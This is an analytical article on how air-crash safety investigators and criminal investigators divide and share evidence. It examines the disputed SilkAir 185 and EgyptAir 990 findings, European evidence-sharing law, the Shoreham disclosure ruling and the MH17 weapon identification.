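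Russell was untrained, so the position of the control column alone might have reflected panic or confusion. The FBI's inference that he crashed intentionally is stronger because the NTSB's recorder data also showed that he had kept control of the aircraft, and agents had his text messages and interviews with people who knew him. FlightGlobal reported that they still found no clear motive. Fortune (2018) wrote that the FBI had said he crashed to commit suicide, but KNKX attributed the suicide ruling to the county medical examiner.

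### The cost of each mistake

Investigators who treat an accident as a crime risk leaving a dangerous fault in other aircraft. After TWA 800, the consequences could have been serious. A consumer representative on the FAA's advisory group objected in 1998 that, by the group's own cost-benefit analysis, doing nothing about the existing fleet would lead to the equivalent of three more such disasters in ten years. The FBI inquiry did not keep the fault from being investigated, because engineers continued to work on the fuel tank throughout. The clearest harm it did was to the witness record, and the long silence about what witnesses had seen is unlikely to have helped the Board persuade people who believed a missile had brought down the aircraft.

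If investigators mistake a crime for an accident, the culprit may be free to attack again while engineers search for a defect that does not exist. Evidence may also disappear before detectives ask for it. FAA tests suggest that explosive residue may last less than two days in seawater. A court may reject an exhibit if nobody recorded who had handled it.

These problems are a reason to preserve evidence to a criminal standard from the first day, whatever the investigators suspect. Tagging and guarding wreckage does little harm to a safety investigation, and subparagraph (C) requires protection of criminal evidence on suspicion alone. Giving one agency control of witnesses does more harm, because memories fade while the other waits. Joint interviews from the start, with an agreed written record, would have given the FBI its evidence and the Board accounts it could test. The FBI's wish for confidentiality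 was a stronger reason to exclude outside parties from interviews than to exclude the Board's own investigators.

The transfer of priority is easiest to defend when the Board goes on investigating, because a mistaken suspicion then does less harm. The law permits this, but the arrangement depends on the FBI sharing what it learns. A low threshold for transferring priority is therefore riskier than it first appears, particularly when the only evidence of a crime is ambiguous.

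Negligence falls outside the provision. After the ValuJet crash of 1996, the Board found that the FAA, the airline and the maintenance company SabreTech shared responsibility. A criminal prosecution followed, based partly on information from the Board's investigation, according to the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000). Mechanics and managers may therefore have reason to fear prosecution even when the NTSB keeps priority and nobody suspects a deliberate act.

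## SilkAir 185 and EgyptAir 990: disputed findings

At Lockerbie and off Long Island, investigators could look for signs of a bomb in the wreckage. Wreckage helps much less when the suspect is a pilot, because an aircraft that a pilot deliberately flies into the sea breaks up much as it would after a loss of control. Investigators then have to infer what the pilot was doing from recorded control movements and sounds. In two crashes of the late 1990s, the States involved studied the same evidence and disagreed about whether a pilot had caused the dive.

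### SilkAir 185

On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River on Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. Neither recorder captured the dive. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped about seven minutes earlier, and the flight data recorder less than a minute earlier.

Indonesia led the safety investigation as the State of Occurrence. In December 2000 its National Transportation Safety Committee reported that it could not determine why the aircraft had left its cruising altitude or why the recorders had stopped. The NTSB, which represented the State of Design, dissented in a letter the same month, arguing that no mechanical fault had caused the crash and that intentional pilot action could explain it. It thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, and that the captain was more likely than the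 first officer to have held the nose down.

Singapore's police looked into the crew's backgrounds, including the captain's finances, and reported no evidence that any of them was suicidal or had a motive for crashing the aircraft. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury in a lawsuit by the families of three victims blamed a defective valve in the 737's rudder control unit and ordered the unit's manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay the families about US$44 million. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, so the jury reached its verdict without the Board's opinion.

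### Why a rudder fault was a serious possibility

The jury's explanation had a precedent in earlier 737 incidents. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585 rolled over and dived on its approach to Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. The NTSB's first report did not identify a cause. On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427 rolled and dived in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In 1996, an Eastwind Airlines crew survived a sudden roll in another 737 and could describe it.

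One main hydraulic unit moved the 737's rudder, and a valve with two slides, one inside the other, controlled its fluid. Engineers found that if the outer slide jammed, the inner one could travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, moving the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. They produced such a jam in the laboratory by feeding hot fluid into a very cold valve. In March 1999, after more than four years of investigation, the NTSB named such a jam as the most likely cause of the USAir crash, and two years later it revised its report on United 585 to match.

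Blaming the pilots of United 585 and USAir 427 would have been wrong, even though the valve from USAir 427 carried no mark that proved a jam. Indonesia was still investigating the SilkAir 737 when the NTSB published its finding on those crashes, so it had good reason to take a hidden rudder fault seriously. But such a fault would not have made the SilkAir plane's two recorders stop minutes apart, so a mechanical explanation of that crash needed at least one further failure.

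### Egypt gives the investigation to the NTSB

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767, took off from New York for Cairo at about 01:20 on 31 October 1999. Half an hour later it crashed into the Atlantic about 60 miles south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the crash was in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the safety investigation as the State of Registry. That day the chairman of Egypt's aviation authority authorised the NTSB by fax to conduct the investigation, and the NTSB accepted on 1 November.

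According to the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*, Egypt expected the two sides to be "a partnership between equals". In *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the NTSB said it had assumed "full responsibility". Annex 13 allows a state to delegate an investigation in full, and the sentence Egypt quotes from its fax contains no reservation, so the NTSB had the stronger legal position. Egypt still had an accredited representative and placed members in every working group.

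Navy remotely operated vehicles recovered the flight data recorder on 9 November and the cockpit voice recorder on 14 November. By Egypt's account, information from the recordings was public within two days, and the NTSB had announced that it was considering turning the investigation over to the FBI. The transfer would have been voluntary, because Congress had not yet passed the statute that now gives the FBI priority. Egypt stood to lose its role as an accredited representative, which does not exist in a criminal inquiry. It objected and asked for its own experts to hear the tape first. The NTSB kept the investigation, and the FBI continued to assist it and looked into the background of the relief first officer, the pilot under suspicion.

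Egypt had a fair complaint about how the cockpit voice recording was translated. The relief first officer had repeated the Arabic phrase "Tawakkalt ala Allah", which an early translation gave as "I place my fate in the hands of God". That sounds like a farewell, but the Sheikh of al-Azhar, Egypt's senior Muslim authority, wrote that ordinary Egyptians use the phrase when they leave home or go about their work. The NTSB normally has a group of specialists from all parties agree on a transcript. Egypt said that NTSB staff had relied on an outside translator before any such group met. The group later changed the translation to "I rely on God", after newspapers had reported the crash as a suicide.

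### The last three minutes

EgyptAir assigned two crews to the ten-hour flight, a command crew and a relief crew. The relief first officer was 59, a former chief flight instructor with more than 5,000 hours on the 767. Relief crews usually took over after three or four hours, but he asked to start about 20 minutes after take-off. The command first officer objected at first, then gave up his seat. After the relief first officer left to move into position, the command first officer said, "Do you see how he does whatever he pleases?"

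Most of the later dispute concerns the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. The 767 has one on the left and one on the right, each driven by three hydraulic actuators. The captain's control column connects directly to the left elevator and the first officer's to the right. A linkage normally moves both together, but if one pilot pulls while the other pushes hard enough, an override lets the two elevators move independently.

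The times below are Eastern Standard Time and come from the NTSB's comparison of the two recorders.

| Time | What the recorders captured |
|---|---|
| 01:48:03 | The captain says he is going to the toilet; the cockpit door sounds 15 seconds later |
| 01:48:30 | Somebody makes a soft three-syllable comment that the transcript lists as unintelligible |
| 01:48:40 | The relief first officer quietly says, "I rely on God" |
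| 01:49:18 | An electric seat motor runs |
| 01:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects with no warning tone; the aircraft stays almost level for eight seconds |
| 01:49:48 | The relief first officer repeats the phrase |
| 01:49:53 | Both throttles move from cruise power to idle |
| 01:49:54 | Both elevators move sharply nose-down and the dive begins |
| 01:49:57 to 01:50:05 | He says the phrase seven more times; people and objects aboard become almost weightless |
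| 01:50:05 | The elevators move further nose-down, to about 5.5 degrees |
| 01:50:06 | The captain, returning, asks loudly, "What's happening?" |
| 01:50:08 | The aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed and an alarm sounds; the relief first officer says the phrase for the eleventh and last time |
| 01:50:15 | The captain asks again, using the relief first officer's name; both elevators start to move back up |
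| 01:50:21 | The elevators split, the left moving nose-up and the right nose-down |
| 01:50:21 to 01:50:23 | The levers that feed fuel to both engines move to cutoff; speed peaks at Mach 0.99 |
| 01:50:24 to 01:50:26 | The throttles move to full power and the speedbrakes extend; the captain asks whether the relief first officer has shut down the engines |
| 01:50:30 | The relief first officer says, "It's shut" |
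| 01:50:31 to 01:50:37 | The captain says "pull", then "pull with me" three times |
| 01:50:37 to 01:50:38 | Both recorders stop as the dead engines cease to supply power |

Radar tracked the aircraft down to about 16,000 feet, back up to 25,000, and into a second dive that ended in the sea at about 01:52:30. Nobody knows what the pilots did during those last two minutes. Even while it was working, the data recorder stored the position of the elevators but not the position of the control columns or the force on them, so investigators had to infer what each pilot was doing with the controls.

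### Egypt's explanation

In a presentation to the NTSB on 28 April 2000, the Egyptian Delegation (2000) set out to show that the relief first officer had not committed "suicide and murder" and that an elevator failure fitted the data. EgyptAir developed the theory in later submissions, proposing that one of the right elevator's three actuators might have failed unnoticed some time before the flight. When a second one jammed, the two would overpower the third and drive the elevator nose-down.

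The theory also included an innocent reason for disconnecting the autopilot. A captain who had flown the same aircraft to Los Angeles the day before said its autopilot had been "hunting" on the approach, and he had switched it off. The relief first officer may also have noticed the control column moving oddly.

Egypt had some physical evidence. Each actuator receives the pilot's command through a pivoting lever called a bellcrank. The bellcrank's rivets are designed to break if the actuator jams, so that the other actuators stay usable. Investigators recovered five of the aircraft's six bellcranks, and the rivets in all five had broken, some in one direction and some in the other. One of the four actuators they recovered had a broken internal pin and a spring coil out of place.

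There was also evidence from other 767s. In March 2000 Boeing told the NTSB that another airline had found broken bellcrank rivets. Egypt wrote to the FAA in June, asking for a review of the elevator design and more frequent checks. In August the FAA ordered a one-time inspection of the worldwide fleet, which found more failed rivets, and in March 2001 it ordered repeated tests. By Egypt's count, inspectors found more than 152 defective rivets and had to replace 52 before the aircraft could fly again, but nobody had explained why the rivets failed.

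After USAir 427, it was reasonable to investigate Egypt's theory of an elevator actuator failure. Parker Hannifin had supplied the 767's elevator actuators as well as the 737's rudder valve, and Egypt reminded the Board that the USAir jam had left no physical trace. But the 767 is better protected against a jam. One faulty valve could reverse the 737's only rudder, whereas Egypt's theory required two failures on the same side of the 767. Even then, the other elevator would still respond to the pilots.

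### Testing the actuator theory

The NTSB's engineers reviewed the ways the elevator system could fail and dismissed most of them because their effects would have been obviously different from those in the accident. They used an instrumented 767 on the ground to study four double failures further, all on the right side. They then calculated where each failure would have put the elevators when the dive began at 280 knots.

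| Double failure on the right side | Right elevator, degrees nose-down | Left elevator, degrees nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Two actuators disconnected from their controls | About 6 | No change |
| Two actuators jammed (Egypt's theory) | About 6 | About 4 |
| One jammed and one disconnected | About 6 | About 2.1 |
| Control cable jammed and also broken | 1.4 to 5.0 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Position recorded on Flight 990 | About 3.8 | About 3.4 |

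Egypt's theory predicts a position close to the recorded one for the left elevator, but its figure for the right elevator, the one that had supposedly failed, is more than two degrees too high. The mismatch grows as the dive continues. A jammed elevator would have stayed where the actuators forced it, easing back only as the airflow overcame them. In ground tests, it did not respond when either control column was pulled. On Flight 990, the right elevator moved up together with the left after the captain returned, and when the two elevators moved in opposite directions, it went further than a failed elevator could have. One cable-failure scenario matched the initial positions but diverged from the recording within seconds.

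The Board also looked for the earlier, unnoticed failure that Egypt's theory required. Such a failure would have left the two elevators at different angles in normal flight. The recorder showed a small difference, but it was only 47% of what a single jammed actuator would have caused in flight, and 27% of what one would have caused on the ground before take-off.

The investigators then examined whether a crew could have saved the aircraft. Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the FAA and the NTSB simulated the first three failures in a Boeing engineering simulator. A single pilot could recover using either control column, even after waiting 20 seconds. The cable failure, which the investigators tested only on the ground, would have been easier to handle.

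Egypt attacked the tests on several grounds:

- The figure of six degrees came from Boeing's calculations, and some of Boeing's predictions had not matched the ground tests. The forces needed to move the controls had been higher on the real aircraft than in the simulator.
- Boeing had no verified data for the 767 above Mach 0.91. For higher speeds the engineers extrapolated, partly from wind tunnel tests of the larger 777.
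- The simulator could not reproduce near-weightlessness, a steep dive at night, or a crew's surprise.

The speed objection does not affect the start of the dive, when the aircraft was flying below Mach 0.91 and flight tests had validated the data. The NTSB calculated that the recorded elevator position would match the first three failures only if the force of the airflow on the elevators were about 79% greater than it had assumed. That would be a very large error. The objection is stronger for the last 15 seconds of the recording, when the elevators split.

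Whether the crew could have recovered the aircraft is weaker evidence for both sides. Egypt correctly pointed out that a crew's failure to save an aircraft in the dark does not rule out a real fault. However, the Egyptian Delegation had reported from tests that the aircraft was recoverable "in all cases of elevator failures and elevator split", and in 2001 Egypt argued that nobody could safely draw conclusions from those tests. The mismatch between the recorded and predicted elevator positions is better evidence against the theory of an elevator fault, because it does not depend on how well a frightened pilot would perform.

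The NTSB measured the gap around the displaced spring at 0.123 inches and the spring wire at 0.031 inches, so even two coils could have fitted into the gap without causing a jam. It found no scrape marks. The rivets had broken on both sides, which fits an impact with the sea better than a fault on the right side alone. Still, the Board conceded that it could not establish from the damaged parts alone whether an actuator had jammed.

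The FAA believed that two failed bellcranks on one side would cause a severe upset from which a crew could recover, but that three might make the aircraft uncontrollable. It said it had no evidence connecting the rivet problem to the crash of Flight 990. Whatever caused the crash, the fleet inspections, which Egypt's insistence on a mechanical cause helped bring about, corrected a hazard in aircraft still in service.

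### Unidentified voices

Egypt disputed the Board's belief that the relief first officer was alone when the dive began. Egypt's best evidence was the comment at 01:48:30. Four Arabic speakers in the transcript group thought they heard something like "control it", and one English speaker thought he heard a word like "hydraulic". The other five members could not make it out. If a second pilot had said "control it" after seeing the column move, that would explain why someone then disconnected the autopilot.

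The Board compared the sound with recordings of six pilots from earlier in the flight. Its pitch and resonance came closest to the relief first officer's voice, but the sample was too short for a firm identification. Egypt replied that he was reportedly uncomfortable speaking English, a sensible objection that nevertheless assumes the words were English. The timing is a bigger problem for Egypt's interpretation, because the recorder shows nothing unusual in the aircraft's behaviour at that moment or in the 75 seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

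The Egyptian Delegation also quoted a report by James Cash, an NTSB engineer, who wrote that the group could not positively attribute several late statements to either the captain or the relief first officer, which "opens the possibility" that others were speaking. The Board later examined the recording in a laboratory and, apart from the one uncertain comment, found no speech after 01:48:30 by anyone other than those two men. It added that another pilot in the cockpit would almost certainly have said something as the aircraft tipped into a dive. The lack of other voices does not prove that no one else was there, but the recorder did pick up the captain's alarm while he was still at the back of the cockpit or outside it.

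Egypt also argued that the recorded actions required a third pilot, because in simulator tests a pilot could not keep the same pull on the column while reaching for the speedbrakes. The recording supports the Board on this point. As the throttles and speedbrakes moved, the left elevator dropped from three degrees nose-up to one and then returned to three, as it would if the captain took one hand off the column to reach for the levers and then put it back.

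### The psychiatrist and the stress measurements

Dr Adel Fouad, a psychiatrist who prepared a report for the Egyptian side, listened to the voice recording, interviewed the relief first officer's family and friends, and read the NTSB's interview summaries. He found no history of mental illness or psychiatric treatment. The relief first officer was cheerful, had a son getting married in two months, and expected almost 400,000 Egyptian pounds when he retired. On the tape he had just praised his dinner. Fouad concluded that suicide was a very remote possibility, because he had found no sign of depression and clear signs of enjoyment.

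The interviews are useful evidence about motive because they make some of the usual explanations, such as debt or a known illness, less likely. But the conclusion goes further than the interviews support. Relatives may not know about a person's distress or may not want to disclose it, and nobody can tell from a calm dinner conversation what a man will do three minutes later. Fouad was also working for one side of the dispute. Even so, Egypt was entitled to complain that the NTSB had ignored him, because the Board's analysis did not discuss his opinion, which Egypt said was the only expert medical opinion in the investigation.

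The NTSB relied on measurements of the pilots' voices. People tend to speak at a higher pitch under stress, and the Board treats a rise of about 30% as the first stage of stress and a rise of 50 to 150% as the second. The relief first officer's pitch rose by no more than 25% while he repeated the phrase and when he said the engines were shut, and he did not speak much faster. The captain's pitch rose by 29% when he first asked what was happening and by up to 65% when he asked the relief first officer to pull.

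Egypt pointed out that 25% and 29% are nearly the same, and that both are below the Board's own threshold. It also asked whether anyone had validated the method for Egyptians speaking Arabic. These criticisms weaken the comparison for the first seconds after the captain's return, but they do not explain why only the captain's voice kept rising, or why the relief first officer did not call for help or answer the questions he was asked while the aircraft was falling.

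EgyptAir 990's relief first officer began repeating "I rely on God" more than a minute before the dive, when the recorders show nothing wrong. Egypt suggested that he was in shock, and pilots do sometimes freeze, but the timing is hard to explain as a reaction to an emergency, whatever the phrase means in daily life.

### Intent: the evidence on each side

The Board's most persuasive evidence is that the throttles moved to idle at about 25 degrees per second, more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, and to a position further back than it could command. A person must therefore have pulled them back. This happened before the elevators moved, so the relief first officer could not have been responding to a dive. Because no warning tone sounded, the Board inferred that he had also disconnected the autopilot by hand, with a double click of the switch on his control wheel.

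The Egyptian Delegation argued that a pilot who wanted to crash would have added power, pushed the elevators to their limit, rolled the aircraft and locked the cockpit door. The elevators could have moved about 15 degrees at cruising speed, and the EgyptAir pilot used about six. These facts make a planned and determined attack less likely, but they do not provide an ordinary reason for cutting the power and pushing the nose down over the ocean at night.

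Egypt did propose one such reason, that the pilot was avoiding another aircraft or object. A pilot who suddenly saw one ahead might well close the throttles and dive. Five radar sites tracked the flight, and only the one at Riverhead, New York, recorded unexplained returns nearby. The Air Force attributed these to interference from a distant radar. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority called the collision theory plausible but said it could not test it because the United States had withheld radar data. By its count, the United States had refused eight of Egypt's 18 requests because the material was classified. Egypt's complaint was legitimate, and the refusals kept it from checking the Air Force's explanation. The theory would still have to explain why the pilot never mentioned an obstacle, even when the captain asked him what was happening.

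For the period after the captain's return, the case depends heavily on the split elevators. The Board concluded that the captain was pulling while the relief first officer pushed. Test pilots of similar height and weight could produce and hold such a split. Egypt attributed the split to shock waves near the speed of sound, and pointed out that the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft, had also behaved oddly. Boeing calculated that aerodynamic effects could explain the ailerons' movement but were too weak to split the elevators. Egypt wanted wind tunnel tests at those speeds to check this but received only limited data.

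The captain's words also supported Egypt's case. He never accused his colleague or told him to let go, and "pull with me" sounds like a request to someone he thought was helping. The Board answered that in a dark cockpit, during an unexplained dive, he could not easily have seen whether the other man was pushing or pulling. That is plausible, and the captain's beliefs are weak evidence of what the relief first officer was doing. The relief first officer's side of the controls was still commanding nose-down a few seconds after the first request. By the end of the recording, though, the right elevator had moved back almost to neutral, which Egypt took as a sign that the relief first officer was trying to recover the aircraft.

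The engine shutdown may have been deliberate, or a confused pilot may have shut the engines down in response to low oil pressure warnings, which near-weightlessness had triggered on both engines. Boeing considered the second explanation and found that the crew's actions did not match its procedures. The captain's surprised question about the engines suggests that he had neither ordered the shutdown nor expected it.

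In its response to the draft, Egypt argued that the Board was inconsistent because it had inferred intent in the SilkAir case from opposite facts. In that case it cited high engine power, a tail trimmed fully nose-down and no attempt to slow the aircraft. On Flight 990 the throttles were at idle, nobody had trimmed the tail nose-down, and the speedbrakes were extended. The speedbrakes do not help Egypt's argument if the captain extended them while trying to save the aircraft. The idle throttles are a real difference, and they suggest that no single control setting identifies a deliberate dive. For EgyptAir 990, the Board relied on the order of events and the absence of any early attempt to stop the dive.

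### What the NTSB found and what it left open

The NTSB adopted its findings on EgyptAir 990 on 13 March 2002. It found that the probable cause was that the aircraft left normal cruise flight and hit the ocean "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs". The next sentence was, "The reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." The NTSB (2002) opened its press release with both sentences.

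The NTSB did not use the word suicide in its own findings on EgyptAir 990. It said only that it had considered possible reasons for the relief first officer's actions and had not reached a conclusion about his intent or motivation. The recorder data gave the Board good grounds for finding that he moved the controls. The data also suggested that he meant to, since he opposed the captain and showed no surprise. But to call the crash a suicide, the Board would have had to decide that he wanted to die, and it had no note, no statement and no established motive. Its finding would still be true if he had been confused or had an undetected mental illness.

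The Board also did not need to settle intent to serve its main safety purpose, which was to find out whether the 767 had a fault that could bring down another aircraft. It answered that question directly in its analysis. Its wording about the pilots is less satisfactory, because every argument about calmness and opposing inputs points towards intent, and a reader can reasonably feel that the Board argued for a conclusion and then declined to state it. Egypt confused cause with motive when it described naming the relief first officer's actions as the cause, without explaining them, as "extraordinary".

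Because the Board left the reason open, it also had little to recommend. The only recommendations it mentioned were two from April 2000, which asked the FAA to require cameras that would record the whole cockpit, including the controls and how people used them. A camera would have shown who was in the cockpit and which way each pilot moved his column. In 2002 the Board still classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

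### How Egypt's response entered the report

The NTSB sent Egypt its draft on 19 April 2001. Egypt replied with 45 numbered comments and its own accident report, accusing the Board of selecting facts to support "a predetermined theory".

The Board revised some of the text in response to Egypt's comments. Egypt had complained that the draft left out the relief first officer's offer to eat first and come back later, an offer that makes his request for the seat look less insistent. The final version includes it. The draft also said he had pushed harder on the column when he "heard the captain returning". Egypt objected that nobody could know what he had heard, and the Board changed this to say that the timing was consistent with his having pushed harder when the captain returned. The Board also described two earlier incidents of stiff elevators on a United Airlines 767 that Egypt had raised,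 and dropped a comparison with pilots' voices in other accidents.

Egypt failed to persuade the Board on the main point, so the Board appended Egypt's dissent to its report, as Annex 13 provides. The full response is Attachment B, directly after the cockpit recording transcript, so readers can check each objection against the analysis and the transcript in the same document. Egypt's own accident report, which has a separate statement of probable cause, went into the public docket instead.

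## Sharing evidence with prosecutors: European law and MH17

The NTSB kept the EgyptAir 990 investigation because American officials decided not to hand it to the FBI. In the European Union, prosecutors and safety investigators commonly open separate inquiries into the same crash, and since 2010 a regulation has governed how they share evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) applies directly in every member state. Under Article 12, when a judicial authority opens its own inquiry, the investigator-in-charge keeps custody of the flight recorders and physical evidence and must be able to trace every item. A judicial official may travel with the evidence, as ICAO also suggests. Investigators need the judicial authority's agreement before running a test that could alter or destroy an item, but may go ahead if they do not get it within two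 weeks of asking. National law can modify this rule.

Like Annex 13, the Regulation requires investigators to report suspected unlawful interference immediately. It adds that they must share the relevant information with the competent authorities. They may also hand over material on request. Control of the crash site may pass to those authorities, but the safety body keeps its right to continue investigating. Unlike American law, the Regulation does not give the police priority.

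The duty to share is subject to Article 14, which protects much the same records as Annex 13, including witness statements, health information and cockpit recordings. Article 14 also restricts the use of flight data, which is not on Annex 13's list. A judge or other competent authority may decide to release any of these records after a balancing test like ICAO's, but may release only the data strictly necessary. The protection still applies when a bomb is suspected, so safety investigators can give detectives a piece of torn metal straight away but need such a decision before handing over a mechanic's statement to them.

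Disputes over custody of evidence tend to start in the first hours at the site, when there is little time to negotiate. The Regulation therefore requires member states to ensure that safety investigators and judicial authorities agree in advance on access to the site, preservation of evidence, regular briefings, exchange of information, proper use of safety information, and resolution of conflicts. It does not prescribe how to resolve a conflict, so the outcome depends largely on what the authorities in each country have agreed.

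### France: the prosecutor takes the wreckage

Article 12 also covers countries where the judiciary may seize evidence, and France is the best-known example. After a fatal airline crash, a French prosecutor normally opens a criminal inquiry, often for involuntary manslaughter, without waiting for signs that the crash was deliberate. Gendarmes place the recorders and wreckage under judicial seal, and the BEA examines them under judicial supervision.

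One argument for this system is that it protects evidence from officials who may have an interest in the outcome. After an Air France A320 crashed at an air show at Habsheim in 1988, the judiciary did not secure the recorders for about ten days, and the captain spent years alleging that somebody had tampered with them. But judicial control can also exclude safety investigators. After the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000, the AAIB, which took part because Britain had helped design and build the aircraft, complained that French judicial authorities had restricted its inspectors' access to the wreckage.

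The Regulation lets the judiciary seize evidence but gives the investigator-in-charge "immediate and unlimited access" to it. When the BEA opened the recorders of Air France 447 in May 2011, it filmed the work and a judicial police officer watched. The Regulation does less to control what prosecutors announce. For example, the Marseille prosecutor held a press conference two days after the Germanwings crash in 2015.

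### The Shoreham ruling

Article 14 requires a judge to weigh disclosure against harm but does not specify how. England's High Court first had to do this in 2016, when the United Kingdom was still a member state. On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. According to Hill Dickinson's *High Court grants access to video but stops short of full disclosure*, police were investigating him for manslaughter by gross negligence, not for a deliberate act. The police asked the court for records that the AAIB held.

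In the High Court's *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the judges treated each kind of record separately:

- They refused to release Hill's statements to the AAIB, and thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release such statements. Disclosure would deter others from speaking openly. It would also be unfair, because AAIB inspectors can compel answers and had no clear practice of cautioning the people they interviewed. The police could question Hill themselves, and had done so.
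- They released film from two cameras in the cockpit. It was a direct record of the flight, and the cameras were there voluntarily, for leisure and commercial reasons, so the judges doubted that disclosure would discourage other pilots from fitting them.
- They refused to release reports on test flights and on the jet's mechanical condition, for reasons in a confidential annex. The police had already dropped their request for speed calculations, which the AAIB was going to publish anyway.

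The police could show the film only to their experts, the prosecution and the defence, and had to return it afterwards. Jurors watched it at Hill's trial in January 2019, but the Law Gazette reported that another judge refused to let prosecutors release it to the media. The jury acquitted Hill that March.

The judges called the deterrent effect on witnesses "serious and obvious" but cited no measurement of it. They also discussed a 2010 Canadian case in which the appeal court had noted that there was no evidence of such an effect. The unfairness of using compelled answers is a firmer reason because it does not depend on predicting how other witnesses will behave. It would apply equally to a surviving pilot whom police suspected of crashing on purpose.

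The ruling on the film is of limited help to police after an airline crash, because the law requires airliners to carry voice recorders. On the same day, the same judges held in *Secretary of State v HM Senior Coroner for Norfolk* that a coroner could not order the release of a cockpit recording from a helicopter crash that killed four people. A Scottish judge had released recorder data in 2015, but said his decision set no precedent.

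### MH17: identifying the weapon

On 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, broke up over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people aboard died, 193 of them Dutch. Within a week, Ukraine, the State of Occurrence, had delegated the safety investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, the Netherlands' independent accident investigator. Regulation 996/2010 does not expressly cover investigations delegated by a non-member state, so the Board worked mainly under Annex 13 and Dutch law.

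A Joint Investigation Team (JIT) of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran the criminal inquiry. In *Joint Investigation Team's reaction to OVV report* (2015), Dutch prosecutors at the Landelijk Parket described the criminal and safety investigations as separate, with the first meant to identify and prosecute the perpetrators and the second to find safety lessons.

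Neither inquiry had a secure crash site. An armed group handed the recorders to a Malaysian official, and the Dutch Safety Board could not begin recovering wreckage until November 2014. The Board's *Appendices to report Crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17* (2015) lists several contacts between the inquiries. The Board's investigators attended a JIT forensic meeting in September 2014, and the Board gave the flight data to the public prosecutor in March 2015. The Board also compared its findings with classified intelligence, which it said confirmed them. Readers cannot check that comparison, so they have to judge the published finding on the physical evidence.

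That evidence was strong. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash*, investigators found steel fragments shaped like cubes and bow ties in the wreckage and in the bodies of three crew members. Some carried traces of aluminium and glass from the aircraft. Paint on two larger pieces matched missile parts from the crash area. The voice recorder had captured a 2.3-millisecond sound wave that came from outside the aircraft, above the left side of the cockpit. The Board concluded that a 9N314M warhead had exploded there, carried by a missile from the Soviet-designed Buk air defence system.

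The Dutch Safety Board calculated that the missile had come from an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. According to its *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*, finding the exact launch site would take forensic work outside the Board's mandate. KROC News' *Investigators Say Russian Made Missile Downed Jetliner* noted that the Board had not considered who launched the missile, but that Ukrainian maps showed the whole area under separatist control.

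Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet to civil traffic, and MH17 was flying legally at 33,000. The Board found that none of the parties had adequately recognised the danger the war posed to airliners flying over it, a safety lesson that did not depend on who launched the missile.

### Russia's objections

Russia took part in the safety investigation because it had supplied radar and communications data. In *Quantum of Obfuscation* (2015), Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, counted 74 written Russian comments on the draft report, 19 of which led to changes. The Dutch Safety Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints objections and replies side by side. The main objections concerned the weapon.

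| Russia's objection | The Board's reply |
|---|---|
| An air-to-air missile could have caused the damage | No known air-to-air missile contains bow-tie fragments, and a simulated 40 kg warhead, typical of such missiles, did not reproduce the damage |
| The mix of fragment shapes did not match a 9N314M, which should have about 24% bow-ties | Nobody could recover every fragment from an explosion at 10 km, and only four had kept close to their original form |
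| The Board had not identified the grade of steel | Manufacturers use low-grade steel from many batches, so a match would not be possible |
| A recovered bow-tie weighed 5.5 grams, but in a Russian test such fragments kept at least 7.2 grams after piercing steel plate | Fragments wear, chip and shatter, and Russia had not announced the test, so other States could not validate it |
| A Ukrainian Buk battery was near the village of Zaroshchenskoye that day | Who had which weapons, and where the launch took place, were matters for the criminal investigation |

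The objection about weight is the strongest. The lack of notice for the test is a procedural answer that does not refute the figure, and the Board did not calculate how much weight a fragment should have lost. But Russia did not identify another source of bow-tie fragments, and the damage pattern and paint also pointed to a Buk. The Board had also refused Ukraine's requests to call the separatists "illegal armed groups", saying that it gave no political interpretation of the conflict.

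The type of warhead mattered to Russia because it affected who might be responsible. Almaz-Antey, the state-owned Russian maker of the Buk, argued in October 2015 that the missile was an older model, which it said Russia had retired, and that it had come from near Zaroshchenskoye. The company had detonated a 9N314M warhead in a test and, according to Meduza's *Dueling logics* (2015), pointed out that the holes characteristic of that warhead did not appear in MH17's skin. The Dutch considered the tests invalid, partly because the tests did not account for how fragments change direction as they pass through a structure.

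In January 2016 the Russian aviation regulator called some of the Board's conclusions "unsubstantiated and inaccurate", International Business Times reported. The Board replied that Russia had offered nothing "new or significant", according to the Central Western Daily. The Russian Federation (2023) submitted Almaz-Antey's reports again in a separate case that Ukraine brought at the International Court of Justice.

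### The convictions and the ICAO decision

The Joint Investigation Team (JIT) investigated the weapon again itself rather than simply adopt the Board's finding. Its detectives explained in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the weapon system* that a criminal case set the bar "much higher". The JIT's *Preliminary results of MH17 investigation* (2016) reports that between 100 and 200 investigators and experts had worked on the case for much of the previous two years. The Flight Safety Foundation, which usually opposes prosecution for honest mistakes, said that prosecution might well be appropriate in this case.

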